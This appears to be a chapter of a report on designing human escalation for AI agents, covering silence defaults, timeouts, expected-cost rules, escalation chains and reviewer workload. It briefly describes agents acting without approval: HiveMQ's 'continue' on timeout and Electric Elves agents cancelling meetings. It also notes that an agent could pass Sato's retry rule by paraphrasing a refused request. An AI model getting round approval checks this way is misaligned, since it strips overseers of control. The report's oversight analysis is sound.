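Grave cases will be rare. Sentinel's 23 out of 24 is based on so few emergencies that its true rate could be as low as about 79%. If one question in 200 is grave, a company would need about 4,800 questions to collect 24 such cases. It can create more by using the paired design from Liu and colleagues. Changing only the bank details on an ordinary $48,000 invoice should raise the severity. Adding a deadline should change the urgency but not the severity. Adding a sentence claiming that finance has approved the account should change neither, and a method that lowers the rank in response has failed the test Amazon cares about.

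The scoring must also stop a method from winning by paging people about everything, so each method should get the same number of pages per night. The better method is the one that leaves fewer grave questions unanswered at their deadline. The comparison should run first on the collected cases and then in a live trial that randomly assigns teams or weeks to each method.

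## What the agent should do when nobody answers

A company can rank a question correctly and still get no answer by the deadline. The agent's *default on silence* is what it does in that case. The company has to choose this default beforehand, because nobody will be there to choose it when the deadline passes.

### Two deadlines

Suppose three lawyers are on the escalation chain for the liquidator's offer, and each has 15 minutes to acknowledge a question. The agent sends its question at 02:10, and the first lawyer acknowledges it at 02:14 and goes back to sleep. Her acknowledgment stops the question from escalating to the other two lawyers, but nobody has answered it.

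The company has to decide by 06:00, when the offer ends, so a lawyer has to start reading the terms by 05:00. Reaching the other two lawyers could take 30 minutes, so the software should page them at 04:30 if there is still no answer, even though the first lawyer has acknowledged the question.

Hospitals have a similar problem with test results. Staff never open some results and review others without ever acting on them. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites estimates that results go without follow-up in 1% to 22.9% of inpatient admissions, depending on the setting and how they are counted. Missed follow-up is more common when a patient moves between care settings. A company might therefore want to check for acknowledged but unanswered questions at every shift change.

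People who accept an alarm don't always act in time, as alarms that call volunteers to cardiac arrests show. *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* covers 1,877 such alarms. Nobody accepted 152 of them (8.1%). For 1,355 alarms, volunteers who had accepted reported afterwards whether they had arrived before the ambulance, and in 883 cases (65%) they had. Volunteers have to travel, which an on-call lawyer doesn't, but a system that recorded only acceptances would not have shown which volunteers arrived late.

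### Timeouts in the Human Escalation Mechanism

Sato's protocol avoids the sleeping lawyer's problem because acknowledging a request doesn't stop the clock. Each person on the list gets an allowance of at least 60 seconds, which starts when the software delivers the request or tries to. If the allowance runs out, the software must notify the next person within 30 seconds. The minimum is too low for people who are asleep, since a company could set up a three-person chain that runs out in four minutes.

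If delivery fails, the software moves to the next person immediately. It counts a request as delivered once the channel confirms it, even if nobody has seen it. *Predictive Dispatch of Volunteer First Responders* cites a study in which 32% of alerted volunteers did not receive the notification. Sato's rule could move quickly past those who had switched their device off (8%) or were out of range (4%). But the largest group (21%) were away from their device. An unattended phone can still confirm delivery, so the software would wait for the whole allowance.

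The company must also decide in advance what happens when someone doesn't answer a request in time. The software is usually set to pass the request to the next person, but it can instead suspend the action, close the session, or approve the action automatically.

Sato restricts automatic approval heavily:

- The software must first check the action against company policy, and suspend it if the policy forbids it.
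- Actions that the company has classed as high-value can never have automatic approval. The software must reject such a setting when it loads the configuration, before any question arises.
- Automatic approval is also forbidden when a policy sent the question to a person in the first place.

Companies can still use automatic approval for some alerts that are only meant to notify someone. For example, a company could let its agent carry on if nobody reacts to a notice that spending with one supplier has passed 80% of its usual level. The $48,000 payment went to a person because of a policy, so the agent cannot release it just because nobody answers. When a company does use automatic approval, it seems to take effect after the first person fails to respond, before the software has tried anyone else.

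Once everyone on the list has run out of time, the action can no longer be approved. The software suspends it unless the company has configured it to close the session instead. A suspended payment waits for what Sato calls a "governance recovery process", which he doesn't describe. For the accounts-payable agent, this could be finance's morning list, as long as someone is assigned to read it.

The rules on late answers are less clear. A finance manager whose 30 minutes ended at 02:40 can apparently still answer during the director's turn, which ends at 03:10, because she is on the list and the request is open. After that, one rule treats a suspended session as still pending, while another requires the software to reject any decision once the list is exhausted. The software might therefore reject an answer the manager sends at 03:15. A company that adopts the protocol should make sure the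 software accepts late answers.

Sato's software and the software in *Faramesh* (2026) both check a late approval against current policy before acting on it. The software in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the whole request and resumes it exactly where it stopped, so the account number that the manager approved can't change during the wait.

### Four defaults compared

The table shows what each default would do with the supplier payment and with the agent's other work.

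| Default on silence | The $48,000 payment | The agent's other work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the one action | Stays on hold, and the question stays open | Continues |
| Stop the whole agent | Stays on hold | Stops |
| Deny | The software cancels it and closes the question | Continues |
| Proceed unless vetoed | Goes to the new account | Continues |

In most published designs, an agent that gets no answer does not take the action. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if an approval step has no timeout, and says the safe fallback is usually to block the operation. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends denial when an approval times out. For actions that are waiting for more information, it requires denial by default and forbids "failing open", or going ahead because a check never finished. *Right to History* (2026) also treats a timeout as a rejection, while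 *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organization choose between ending the action and holding it.

Holding and denying a payment both keep the money in the company's account, but a hold leaves finance with an open question in the morning, while a denial leaves a cancelled payment and a log entry that looks as if someone refused it. After a denial, the agent may also have already told the supplier that the company rejected the invoice. *AutoSwarm* (2026) keeps the question open when a wait expires and never counts the missing answer as an acceptance. Denial suits questions that are worthless once they are late, such as the one about the courier discount that lapses in ten minutes. A company that denies by default should record silence separately from a person's "no".

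Stopping the whole agent, as ESCALATE.md's template does, also delays every other supplier's payment. That can be right if the question casts doubt on the agent itself, for example because an intruder may be controlling it. Otherwise, the agent can usually carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* recommends this, but says the software must refuse new actions if too many in one session are already waiting.

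*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives another reason to hold only the one action. In its model, several agents share one person who is available only some of the time. While an agent waits for an answer, it can do unrelated work or look for the answer itself, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person may answer while it works. In practice, an agent that pays suppliers at 02:00 should check their bank details the afternoon before, so that it can raise any questions while finance is still in the office. The model assumes that people always answer correctly. It also doesn't include a default action for when nobody answers, because every question stays open until it is answered or withdrawn.

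Proceeding unless someone objects is the riskiest default. *Escalation and Governance*, a post on a personal blog, reserves it for actions that are reversible or have limited effects. In its example, an agent announces that it will merge a code change in 15 minutes unless someone clicks "Veto". Irreversible actions need explicit approval, and the agent works on something else until it gets it. However, the veto doesn't help if the notice arrives while everyone is asleep. A company could count the 15 minutes only during working hours, or start the countdown when someone opens the notice.

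Not acting can also do harm. If nobody answers the agent's question about the half-moved customer records, a hold leaves both halves unusable all night. Before the move begins, the company should decide that the agent will move everything back if it gets no answer, and should test that the agent can do it.

### HiveMQ's supervised mode

HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes a product in which silence can count as approval. HiveMQ sells software for connecting industrial equipment, and customers can build agents on it. Each agent action runs in one of three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks and waits for a set time. In the controlled lane, it should act only after a person explicitly approves.

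When a supervised request times out, the agent applies one of three settings. "Continue" carries out the action as if someone had approved it, "skip" leaves it out of the current cycle, and "reject" cancels it. By default, the agent waits five minutes and then continues. HiveMQ recommends supervision for reversible actions, such as adjusting an alert threshold, and the default is reasonable for those. But at night, five minutes can easily pass before anyone sees the request, so the word "supervised" may suggest more protection than customers get.

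When a request times out, the agent looks for a timeout setting on the individual action, then on the lane, then for the agent as a whole, and finally uses the built-in default. The agent-wide setting is "continue" unless the customer changes it, and the built-in default is also "continue". If neither a controlled action nor its lane has a setting, the agent could therefore run the action without approval, although according to another part of the guide it won't. HiveMQ tells customers to set controlled actions to "reject". A team should also test the behavior by leaving a harmless request unanswered.

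For agents that run overnight, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or using a short timeout followed by "continue" for actions that can tolerate it. In one place, it also suggests relaxing a controlled lane to supervised for off-hours runs. The highest-impact actions would then no longer need approval while nobody is watching. With the default settings, an agent in that lane would send the $48,000 at 02:15.

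One of HiveMQ's examples shows that "reject" isn't always cautious. An agent finds that a production line has failed quality checks and asks to stop it. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. This may be the right choice, since stopping a line is expensive, but the factory could produce faulty goods until morning.

### How often a three-person chain goes unanswered

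The right default depends partly on how often nobody answers. As an invented example, suppose a question goes to three people in turn, and each has 15 minutes to answer and a 70% chance of doing so. If their responses are independent, the chance that all three miss the question is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and the longest wait is 45 minutes.

The first person's time runs out in 30% of cases, the second's in 9% and the third's in 2.7%. That averages 0.417 expired deadlines per question, or 6.3 minutes of waiting, plus the time the successful responder takes.

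The calculation assumes that the paging channel always works. If every page goes through one channel that fails 2% of the time, the chance of an answer falls to 0.98 × 97.3%, or 95.4%. Adding a fourth person would raise this to 97.2%. Adding a second, independent channel with the same failure rate would raise it to 97.3%, and a backup phone service is much cheaper than another person on the rotation.

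At night, people's chances of answering are not independent, because whatever keeps one person from answering often affects the others. They are asleep at the same hours and away on the same public holidays, and a phone update may have silenced the same app for all of them. Suppose that each of three people answers with probability 0.9 on half of nights and 0.5 on the other half. Each person still answers 70% of the time on average, but all three miss the question on 0.1% of good nights and 12.5% of bad ones. That averages 6.3%, compared with 2.7% if each answered independently with probability 0.7 every night.

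| Assumption | Someone answers |
|---|---|
| Independent responses, channel always works | 97.3% |
| Independent responses, channel fails 2% of the time | 95.4% |
| Good and bad nights, channel always works | 93.7% |
| Good and bad nights, channel fails 2% of the time | 91.8% |

Whenever people's chances of answering rise and fall together, bad nights add more missed questions than good nights remove, whatever the exact numbers. On a known bad night, such as New Year's Eve, the company should expect an answer only 87.5% of the time, even if the channel works.

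### When waiting costs more than a mistake

An early experiment with office agents failed both by waiting too long and by acting too soon. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group an agent to handle meetings and other routine tasks. At first, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The team then had the agents act alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

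Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. They value a decision at its expected quality minus the cost of waiting for it. If the agent asks a person and takes over after time *T*, the plan's value is the sum of two parts. The first adds up the value of the person's decision at each moment before *T*, weighted by the chance that the person responds then. The second is the value of the agent's own decision at *T*, multiplied by the chance that the person has not responded by then.

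If a company assumes that the person will eventually answer correctly and that each hour of delay costs the same, this reduces to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for when to ask, with the cost of further waiting in place of the cost of asking. Let *c* be the hourly cost of delay, *t* the expected wait from now on, *p* the probability that acting alone would be a mistake, and *L* the loss from that mistake. The agent should hold while

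*c* × *t* < *p* × *L*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier payment is fraudulent. The expected loss from paying is then 10% of $48,000, or $4,800. A three-person chain that started at 02:10 would run out at 02:55, about six hours before finance opens. Waiting until then would cost $3,000, so the agent should hold the payment. If finance didn't open until about 13:00, the ten-hour wait would cost $5,000, and the rule would no longer favor holding. The break-even wait is 9.6 hours. The $375 that the delay has already cost by 02:55 doesn't count, because no choice can recover it.

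A company can also use the rule to decide how much to spend on preventing unanswered questions. If 2.7% of such questions go unanswered and each then waits six hours, the average cost per question asked is about $80. At 8.2%, the worst case in the table above, it is about $250. Even at that rate, one such question a month costs $3,000 a year, far too little to justify hiring another person for the rotation.

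Delay matters much less for many agents than for this one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that the most common limit on a deployed agent's response time was minutes, and that 17% of agents had no defined limit. Some agents processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. For work like this, *c* is close to zero, so holding is nearly always right.

The agent may also be able to postpone the deadline. Friday could delay a meeting by 15 minutes, which inconvenienced people but gave the user longer to reply. The payment agent could ask the supplier, through its old contact details, to accept payment a day late. If that costs $200, it is better than both waiting at $500 an hour and risking $48,000. But the agent has to plan the total delay. One Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

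### Limits of the rule

The company rarely knows *p*. Suppose that finance checked 40 changes of bank details last year and found four frauds. This gives the 10% in the example, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 24%. The break-even wait then ranges from about 3 to 23 hours, so the same records could support either paying or holding at 02:55.

A fraudster can also change *p*. If the agent pays when the expected wait is long, a fraudster will send the new bank details just before a holiday weekend. Fraud would then be more common among unanswered questions than in finance's records. If the agent holds the payment by default, the fraudster has no reason to pick a time when nobody will answer.

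The person who eventually answers may also be wrong. If finance would still miss two in ten frauds, waiting lowers the risk from 10% to 2%, so it avoids an expected loss of $3,840 instead of $4,800. The break-even wait falls from 9.6 hours to 7.7.

Some delays cost nothing until a deadline. If nobody answers the question about the liquidator's offer by 06:00, the company loses the parts. Scerri and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost of waiting vary in any way, as long as it never decreases over time. For such an offer, the company should compare the value of the parts with the $60,000 claim and put most of its effort into reaching a lawyer before the deadline.

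The rule also treats every loss as an amount of money that the company can average over many cases. That is reasonable for a business that can survive losing $48,000. It doesn't work for a loss that would bankrupt the company, or for an injury or the release of someone's medical records, where no later gain makes up for the harm. A company should leave such cases out of the calculation and have the agent hold, unless holding would cause the harm.

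The rule doesn't give an agent authority to act. If finance is closed from Saturday night until Monday morning, the cost of delay passes $4,800 on Sunday, but the agent still has no right to send the money. The company could use this result when writing its policy, either to let the agent pay a small part of a late invoice into the old account or to put someone from finance on call at weekends. If it has done neither, the agent should hold the payment, keep asking, and report what the delay is costing.

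### Data for setting the deadlines

Sato and HiveMQ both specify timeouts without evidence of how quickly people answer. A company can collect that evidence itself. Sato's protocol logs when the software sent each request, whether the channel delivered it, and when each person answered or ran out of time. AWS recommends keeping similar records. The company would also need to record when someone first opened the request and whether the answer was right.

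The most useful figure for setting the acknowledgment deadline is how many more people respond with each extra minute. If 70% respond within 15 minutes and only 2% more in the next 15, a longer deadline just delays the next page. But if another 20% respond between minutes 15 and 20, a 15-minute deadline wakes a second person unnecessarily in a fifth of cases. The decision deadline depends instead on how long people take to decide once they start, and whether they make more mistakes when they have less time.

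The company should analyze nights and holidays separately and check how often, when one person in the chain misses a question, the next person misses it too. If responses were independent, the second person would miss 30% of the questions that the first had missed. In the example with good and bad nights, the second person would miss 43% of them. Out of 100 night-time questions, the company would expect about three to go unanswered by everyone in the first case and six in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Few companies will have that many real questions at night, so they may need unannounced test pages, which would wake people for nothing.

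The company could test a 10-minute deadline against a 20-minute one by randomly choosing which to use each week. It would then compare how many questions had a correct answer by their decision deadline and how many people it woke to get those answers.

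## Who should be asked next

Escalation chains usually pass an unanswered question to someone more senior. If the finance manager sleeps through the payment question, it goes to the finance director at 02:40. But the manager's silence doesn't show that the question needs someone more senior. Another finance manager with the same powers could answer it just as well, and would probably know more about suppliers than the director does.

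If a manager replies "I can't decide this" to an agent's question about a supplier, that suggests the question should go to a different kind of person. The manager may not know enough about the supplier or may not have permission to approve the amount, and the right person to ask next often depends on which it is.

### Functional and hierarchical escalation

FitSM's *Part 0* (2016), the vocabulary for a free family of IT service management standards, defines escalation as a change of responsibility for a case. Hierarchical escalation transfers the case to someone with more authority, while functional escalation transfers it to someone with different competencies or privileges.

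The word "privileges" is important for the supplier payment. If the engineer on call passes the question to a finance manager to get permission, the escalation is still functional, because the manager has a different role and doesn't outrank the engineer. Only the step from manager to director is hierarchical. A company can therefore often find the authority it needs in someone with a different role, rather than someone more senior.

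Other definitions are narrower. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines functional escalation as involving a technical team with more expertise, while hierarchical escalation may only inform IT management about a serious incident. If a company adopts that meaning for agents' questions, it should say whether the director needs to decide or just to know, because a director who only needs to know can be told in the morning. *Escalation & Coverage in On-Call for Modern Engineering* (Yang, 2025), a post for the paging company Rootly, recommends going to specialists to solve problems and to managers for resources and priorities between teams. That is sensible for outages, but the payment needs neither a technical fix nor more staff.

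### GitLab's rotations of experts

GitLab's second on-call tier is a good example of functional escalation. Each rotation covers one subject and lists the problems that justify a page. The table gives five of them.

| Rotation | Example of a reason to page | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Code storage | Many customers' attempts to read or save code are failing | Weekdays, with a two-hour daily gap |
| Databases | A failed database change is blocking a release | Weekdays, best effort |
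| Purchases and billing | Billing failures are affecting customers | Weekdays, business hours |
| Security risk management | Customers can't open the pages that list vulnerabilities | Weekdays, 07:00 to 23:00 UTC |
| Technical escalation | A non-standard fix needs experienced judgment first | Every day, best effort |

Before paging an expert, the first-tier engineer must follow the written instructions for the affected system and record what they tried. GitLab expects experts to respond within 15 minutes during their coverage hours. It started the program in 2025 and wanted experts available around the clock, but many teams couldn't provide that. The pilot covers weekdays only. GitLab considers this acceptable because 90% of its Severity 1 and 2 incidents happen in ordinary working hours.

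GitLab has staff in Asia, Europe and the Americas, so its experts can cover most of a weekday without working at night. A company whose whole finance team works in one city can't do this. GitLab's 90% figure also doesn't show when an agent will raise questions, since an agent may do most of its work at night or at weekends. At weekends and on holidays, when the experts are off duty, GitLab's critical escalations go to the incident manager on call and to infrastructure leaders, so the functional route becomes largely hierarchical.

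GitLab's technical escalation rotation comes closest to a service for decision requests. GitLab reserves it for cases where experience and seniority make the difference, such as "one-way door" decisions, which are hard or impossible to reverse. An engineer can call on it whether or not the fix also needs management approval, so GitLab treats expert judgment and approval as separate needs. GitLab warns that coverage is thin and that pages may go unanswered, especially during Asia-Pacific hours. It is hard to staff a reliable rotation with the people whose judgment is most useful for such decisions.

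### The highest-authority rule

Under Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism, an agent can't act alone in medicine, aviation or nuclear operations. Its request must go to the "highest-authority" chain of people. A company can't remove these fields from the rule or narrow them. Whoever approves the action must give written reasons, and the software rejects an approval without them.

Such a rule stops a company from sending a dangerous decision to a junior employee who happens to be awake, and it makes someone with real power answerable for the result. But it also covers routine decisions. Sato's definition of aviation includes crew scheduling, so a question about replacing a pilot who calls in sick would go to the highest chain. The definition of medicine includes all prescriptions. Senior people would then spend much of their time on questions that a scheduler or a ward doctor could answer better.

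Sato's own example suggests choosing the next person by expertise. Before an agent starts a patient's next cycle of chemotherapy, the software sends the request to the "oncologist of record", who reviews the laboratory results and approves the treatment within a set time. If "highest authority" means the hospital's management, this example breaks the rule. If it means the person with the final say over this patient's treatment, the oncologist qualifies, but so would many people well below the top of an organization. The second reading is much more useful, and a company that adopts the protocol should write it into its policy.

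The rule doesn't apply to the supplier payment. A company could add "payments to new bank details" to its own list of high-stakes actions. Sato requires a review for actions on that list but lets the company choose the chain, so the company would still have to decide who belongs on it.

### Three people who could get the payment question

| Person | Reachable at 02:10? | May release $48,000? | Knows the supplier? |
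|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on call | Yes | No | No |
| Finance director | Possibly, by phone | Yes | No |
| Contract owner, who manages the supplier's contract | Asleep | No | Yes |

Each of the three can help with only part of the question. The engineer can only tell the agent to hold the payment. The contract owner may know that the supplier mentioned a new bank last month, or that the person who supposedly sent the email left in the spring. The director has the authority to release the money but would have to rely on the agent's summary, so a director who approved the payment at 02:40 would be making the same guess as the agent.

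The best argument for asking the contract owner next is that the uncertainty is about facts. If the owner can help confirm the new account at 02:40, the company avoids waiting until 09:00 and saves about $3,200. But the owner can't release the payment, so the company would also have to wake someone from finance. Whatever the owner remembers, someone would still have to call the supplier, who may not pick up at that hour. For most companies, holding the payment would be better than waking two people for a chance of saving $3,200.

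The director is the better person to ask about the liquidator's offer. The production team may want the parts, while finance wants to keep its $60,000 claim. An expert in either department can explain what that department would lose, but only someone above both can choose between them. A director should also get questions that involve an exception to company policy or a loss larger than a manager is allowed to accept.

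A company could have responders who can't settle a question say whether they lack facts or permission. If they lack facts, they consult someone who has them and stay responsible for the decision. If they lack permission, the question goes to the nearest person who has it. If nobody replies, it goes to another person with the same role. Senior managers get involved when departments disagree or the possible loss is too large for anyone below them to approve.

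Under Sato's protocol, the software accepts decisions only from people on the request's list. This stops an engineer from approving the payment to be helpful, but it would also reject an answer from the contract owner. The company can leave the owner off the list and have the finance manager record the owner's advice among the reasons for her decision.

### A rotation or a named owner

The company must also decide whether the same person should answer all the questions about a supplier. In a rotation, questions go to whoever is on duty, so somebody should be available. A named owner knows the supplier and remembers earlier decisions, but can't answer while asleep or on holiday and will eventually change jobs.

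Hospitals accept the drawbacks of rotation because patients need care at night. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the doctor on the night shift looks after more patients, doesn't know most of them, and has less supervision from senior colleagues. A finance manager on a night rotation would be in a similar position if she covered all the company's suppliers.

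Software engineers also have to choose whom to ask when they want a colleague to review a code change. A code review is more like a decision request than an outage is. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes three large experiments at Meta on how to choose the reviewer.

Meta's older software for suggesting code reviewers relied heavily on who had last edited the code, and it often suggested people who had since moved to other projects. A company's list of contract owners could become outdated in the same way. The replacement gave the most weight to how long a candidate had recently spent looking at the author's changes (34%) and how many reviews the candidate was assigned (31%). Having edited the same files counted for only 5%. The replacement's suggestions matched the actual reviewers 14 percentage points more often. This suggests that recent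 involvement is a better guide than a record of past ownership, though it doesn't prove that the people suggested were the best reviewers.

In another experiment, with 28,000 authors, the software favored reviewers who had less work. Authors accepted these suggestions when the reviewer had reasonable expertise. Otherwise they tended to look further down the list for someone more experienced. An agent that follows a fixed rotation can't do that, so the company has to make sure everyone on the rotation knows enough to answer.

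### How much a good handover can recover

A rotation loses less context if people hand over well. The best evidence comes from I-PASS, a program that taught doctors in training to hand over patients in a standard form. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared six months before the program with six months after it on children's wards at nine hospitals. The table applies the five parts of I-PASS to the supplier payment.

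| Part of I-PASS | In the payment case |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Severity 1, but it can wait until 09:00 |
| Patient summary | $48,000 invoice from an existing supplier; new bank details came by email yesterday |
| Action list | Finance calls the supplier's old number at 09:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If the supplier denies the change, block the new account and tell the fraud team |
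| Synthesis by receiver | The next manager repeats the plan in her own words |

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no separate control group, so something else that improved over the same period may explain the drop. This is less likely because the hospitals started the program at different times, and harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed. The program also included workshops, role-playing and feedback from senior doctors, so a company that only copies the five headings shouldn't expect the same gain.

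Later results are more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports better handovers but no significant change in readmissions, infections or other clinical outcomes among about 2,000 patients. Those outcomes depend on much more than handovers, so the study may have missed a real benefit. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats the benefits for doctors in training as clear, but recommends studying how well the method lasts among more experienced physicians. A company's finance managers are probably more like the experienced physicians.

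None of these studies compared a rotation with a single owner. Starmer and colleagues showed that a good handover is better than a poor one, but not how much context a good handover still loses. A decision request may also be easier to hand over than a patient, because the invoice and the emails don't change overnight.

### Whether different people give the same answer

A rotation also exposes the agent to different people's judgment. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same cases, and their prices differed far more than the company's executives had expected. Similarly, in Starmer and colleagues' study, two physicians classified each suspected incident as harm, a lesser error or neither, and they agreed on 70%. Their agreement scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect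 agreement.

A single owner would be more consistent, but perhaps by less than expected. Clinicians in the Sentinel test agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their own earlier ratings about 76% of the time. If payment questions were similar, having a single owner would remove less than half of the inconsistency.

Inconsistent answers are a particular problem when an agent can ask again. Suppose three managers, judging independently, would each wrongly approve a certain payment 10% of the time. If the agent asks them on successive shifts until one agrees, the chance of a wrong approval rises to 27%. For requests that ask a person to clarify something before the agent acts, Sato forbids the agent to try the same action again after a refusal unless it gives a substantially different goal. One permitted test is whether at least 30% of the wording has changed, which an agent could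 pass by paraphrasing. The rule also applies only within one session. Attaching the refusal to the invoice would protect a company better, because the next manager would see it however the agent worded the request.

### A record of past answers

A record of past decisions can give the people on a rotation some of what an owner would remember. When the payment question arrives, the software could show the manager the last three changes of bank details, what her colleagues decided, and why. If she chooses differently, she can explain what makes this case different.

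Sato's protocol partly provides for this. People can attach their reasons to any decision, and the software stores them permanently and lets others look them up. But the software only checks that the required fields are filled in, so it would accept "looks fine". A useful entry would include the facts that decided the matter, such as "the supplier confirmed the new account by phone". A manager could then check whether the same is true of a later case.

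A record can also spread a mistake. Suppose each manager, judging alone, answers one question in ten wrongly. Over 20 similar questions, independent managers would make about two mistakes, and the disagreement between their answers might lead someone to investigate. If everyone copies the first answer, there is a 90% chance of no mistakes and a 10% chance of 20. The average is still two, but when the first answer is wrong, there is no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

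For example, the first manager might accept an email from the supplier's usual address as proof of a new account. The email proves nothing if a fraudster has taken over the mailbox, but colleagues who read the record would see accepting it as normal practice. The company can reduce this risk by having each manager make a provisional decision before seeing the record. It should also note in each entry how the case turned out, and give old decisions an expiry date.

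Someone also needs the authority to overturn past answers. Sato's records are permanent, so a correction has to be a new entry, and the software should show it wherever the old answer appears. The software should also find the other payments that managers approved for the same reason. Even if a rotation answers the questions, overturning answers is a good job for a named owner, who can do it during working hours.

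### Paging everyone at once

Some chains end by contacting a whole group. In one GitLab process, software contacts a different engineer every two minutes on weekdays. If six attempts fail, it contacts all backend engineering managers and asks them to find someone. Another rotation ends with a message to everyone active in a chat channel.

Paging a group may cause the bystander effect, in which people act late or not at all because nobody in particular is responsible. In the best-known experiment on this effect, published by Darley and Latané in 1968, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Those who believed that others could hear it too were slower to get help and less likely to get it at all. Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of street conflicts and found that somebody usually stepped in, and that this was more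 likely when more people were present.

Both findings can be true, because the experiment measured whether a given person helps and the footage showed whether anyone does. Suppose a manager paged alone answers 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time when she knows four colleagues have also been paged. If the five respond independently, the chance that at least one answers is still 83%. A group page becomes worse than paging one person only if each manager's chance of answering falls below about 21%.

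The people in both studies were awake and had no duty to respond. A paging list is more like the intercom study than the street study, because managers at home can't see whether a colleague has taken the question. Software can fix this by showing everyone on the list who has taken it.

The evidence from Meta is closer to the agent's situation. Engineers there often asked a whole team for a review without naming anyone. In an experiment with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues had software assign each review to one of the three most suitable people, chosen at random. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and they found no sign that reviewers were rushing. These were daytime reviews, so the result is weak evidence about pages at night. But choosing at random from a few qualified people helped, which suggests that a company can get some of the benefit of ownership by naming a person for each question.

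A group page has another drawback for decision requests. Several engineers can investigate an outage together, but the first valid answer to a payment request is final, and Sato's software rejects any that arrive later. If a half-asleep manager approves the payment at 02:55 and a colleague who has read the file says "hold" at 02:56, the approval stands. The group page should therefore ask for one person to take the question, and only that person should be able to answer it. It should also go only to people with the authority to decide. A company should skip the group page for a question that can wait until 09:00.

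### Comparing a rotation with an owner

A company could settle the matter for its own questions with an experiment that randomly divides its suppliers into three groups. Questions about the first group would go to a named owner, with a deputy for absences. Questions about the second would go to a rotation, and questions about the third would go to a rotation with a record of past answers. The company should assign whole suppliers rather than individual questions, because an owner's advantage comes from seeing the same supplier repeatedly.

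As in the test of deadlines, the company could count how many correct answers arrive in time and how many people are woken. It should also occasionally repeat a settled question under another supplier's name to see whether the answer changes. It should report nights and holidays separately, because owners are most likely to be missing then. The trial should last long enough for some owners to change jobs.

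The company can't answer the question from past records alone, because the records don't show what a different person would have decided. Rigby and colleagues also found that tests on historical data can give different results from live experiments. A live trial would need about 430 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 10% to 5%, and more if wrong answers tend to cluster by supplier.

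If the rotation with a record does as well as the owners, the company can stop relying on particular people. If the owners do clearly better by day but miss questions at night, the company could let the rotation hold payments overnight and leave approvals to the owners in the morning.

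## How many questions people on call can answer well

Each person can answer only so many questions in a shift, whether the questions go to a rotation or to a named owner. Even a small share of agents' actions can produce a large number of questions. An essay on HackerNoon, a site for technology writers, gives an example in which 50 agents each make 20 tool calls an hour (in a tool call, the agent uses other software, for example to send an email). If the company sends 10% of those 1,000 calls to people for review, reviewers get 100 requests an hour. The essay credits these figures only to "one analysis", and they look like assumptions rather than measurements.

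At 100 requests an hour, a 12-hour shift brings 1,200 requests, while Google's norm allows two incidents. The gap in working time is much smaller. Google's incidents take six hours on average, so two take 12 hours. If each decision takes two minutes, 1,200 decisions take 40 hours, a little over three times as long. The essay's estimate of more than three full-time staff implies roughly the same two minutes per request.

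A reviewer could plausibly answer a request to run a familiar command in two minutes, but probably not a request to change bank details. At ten minutes each, the same 1,200 requests would take 200 hours and keep almost 17 people busy for the whole shift. These estimates also leave out the effort of switching subjects. A reviewer taking two minutes per request could face 180 unrelated decisions in the six hours an engineer may spend on one incident.

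The essay opens with an apparently invented reviewer who approves 94 decisions by 11 a.m., spending an average of eleven seconds on each. At that speed, 100 requests an hour would take one person about 18 minutes. A company might conclude that it had plenty of staff when nobody was reading the requests properly.

### Waiting times for a single reviewer

Suppose one reviewer takes two minutes on average to decide, so she can answer at most 30 requests an hour. If 20 arrive each hour, she is busy two-thirds of the time. Some requests arrive while she is working on others, and the average wait before she starts on a request is 4 minutes. At 27 an hour, it is 18 minutes. The standard formula is

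*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *W* is the average wait, *s* is the average time per decision, and *ρ* is the share of her time that the requests take up. At 20 an hour, *ρ* is 2/3 and *W* is 2 × 2, or 4 minutes. At 27 an hour, *ρ* is 0.9 and *W* is 2 × 9, or 18 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | Almost none |
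| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 0.4% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 59% |

When 30 or more requests arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. The last few requests added to the hourly load therefore cause most of the waiting, and a reviewer who seems to have 10% of her time free is already too busy for a question with a 30-minute deadline.

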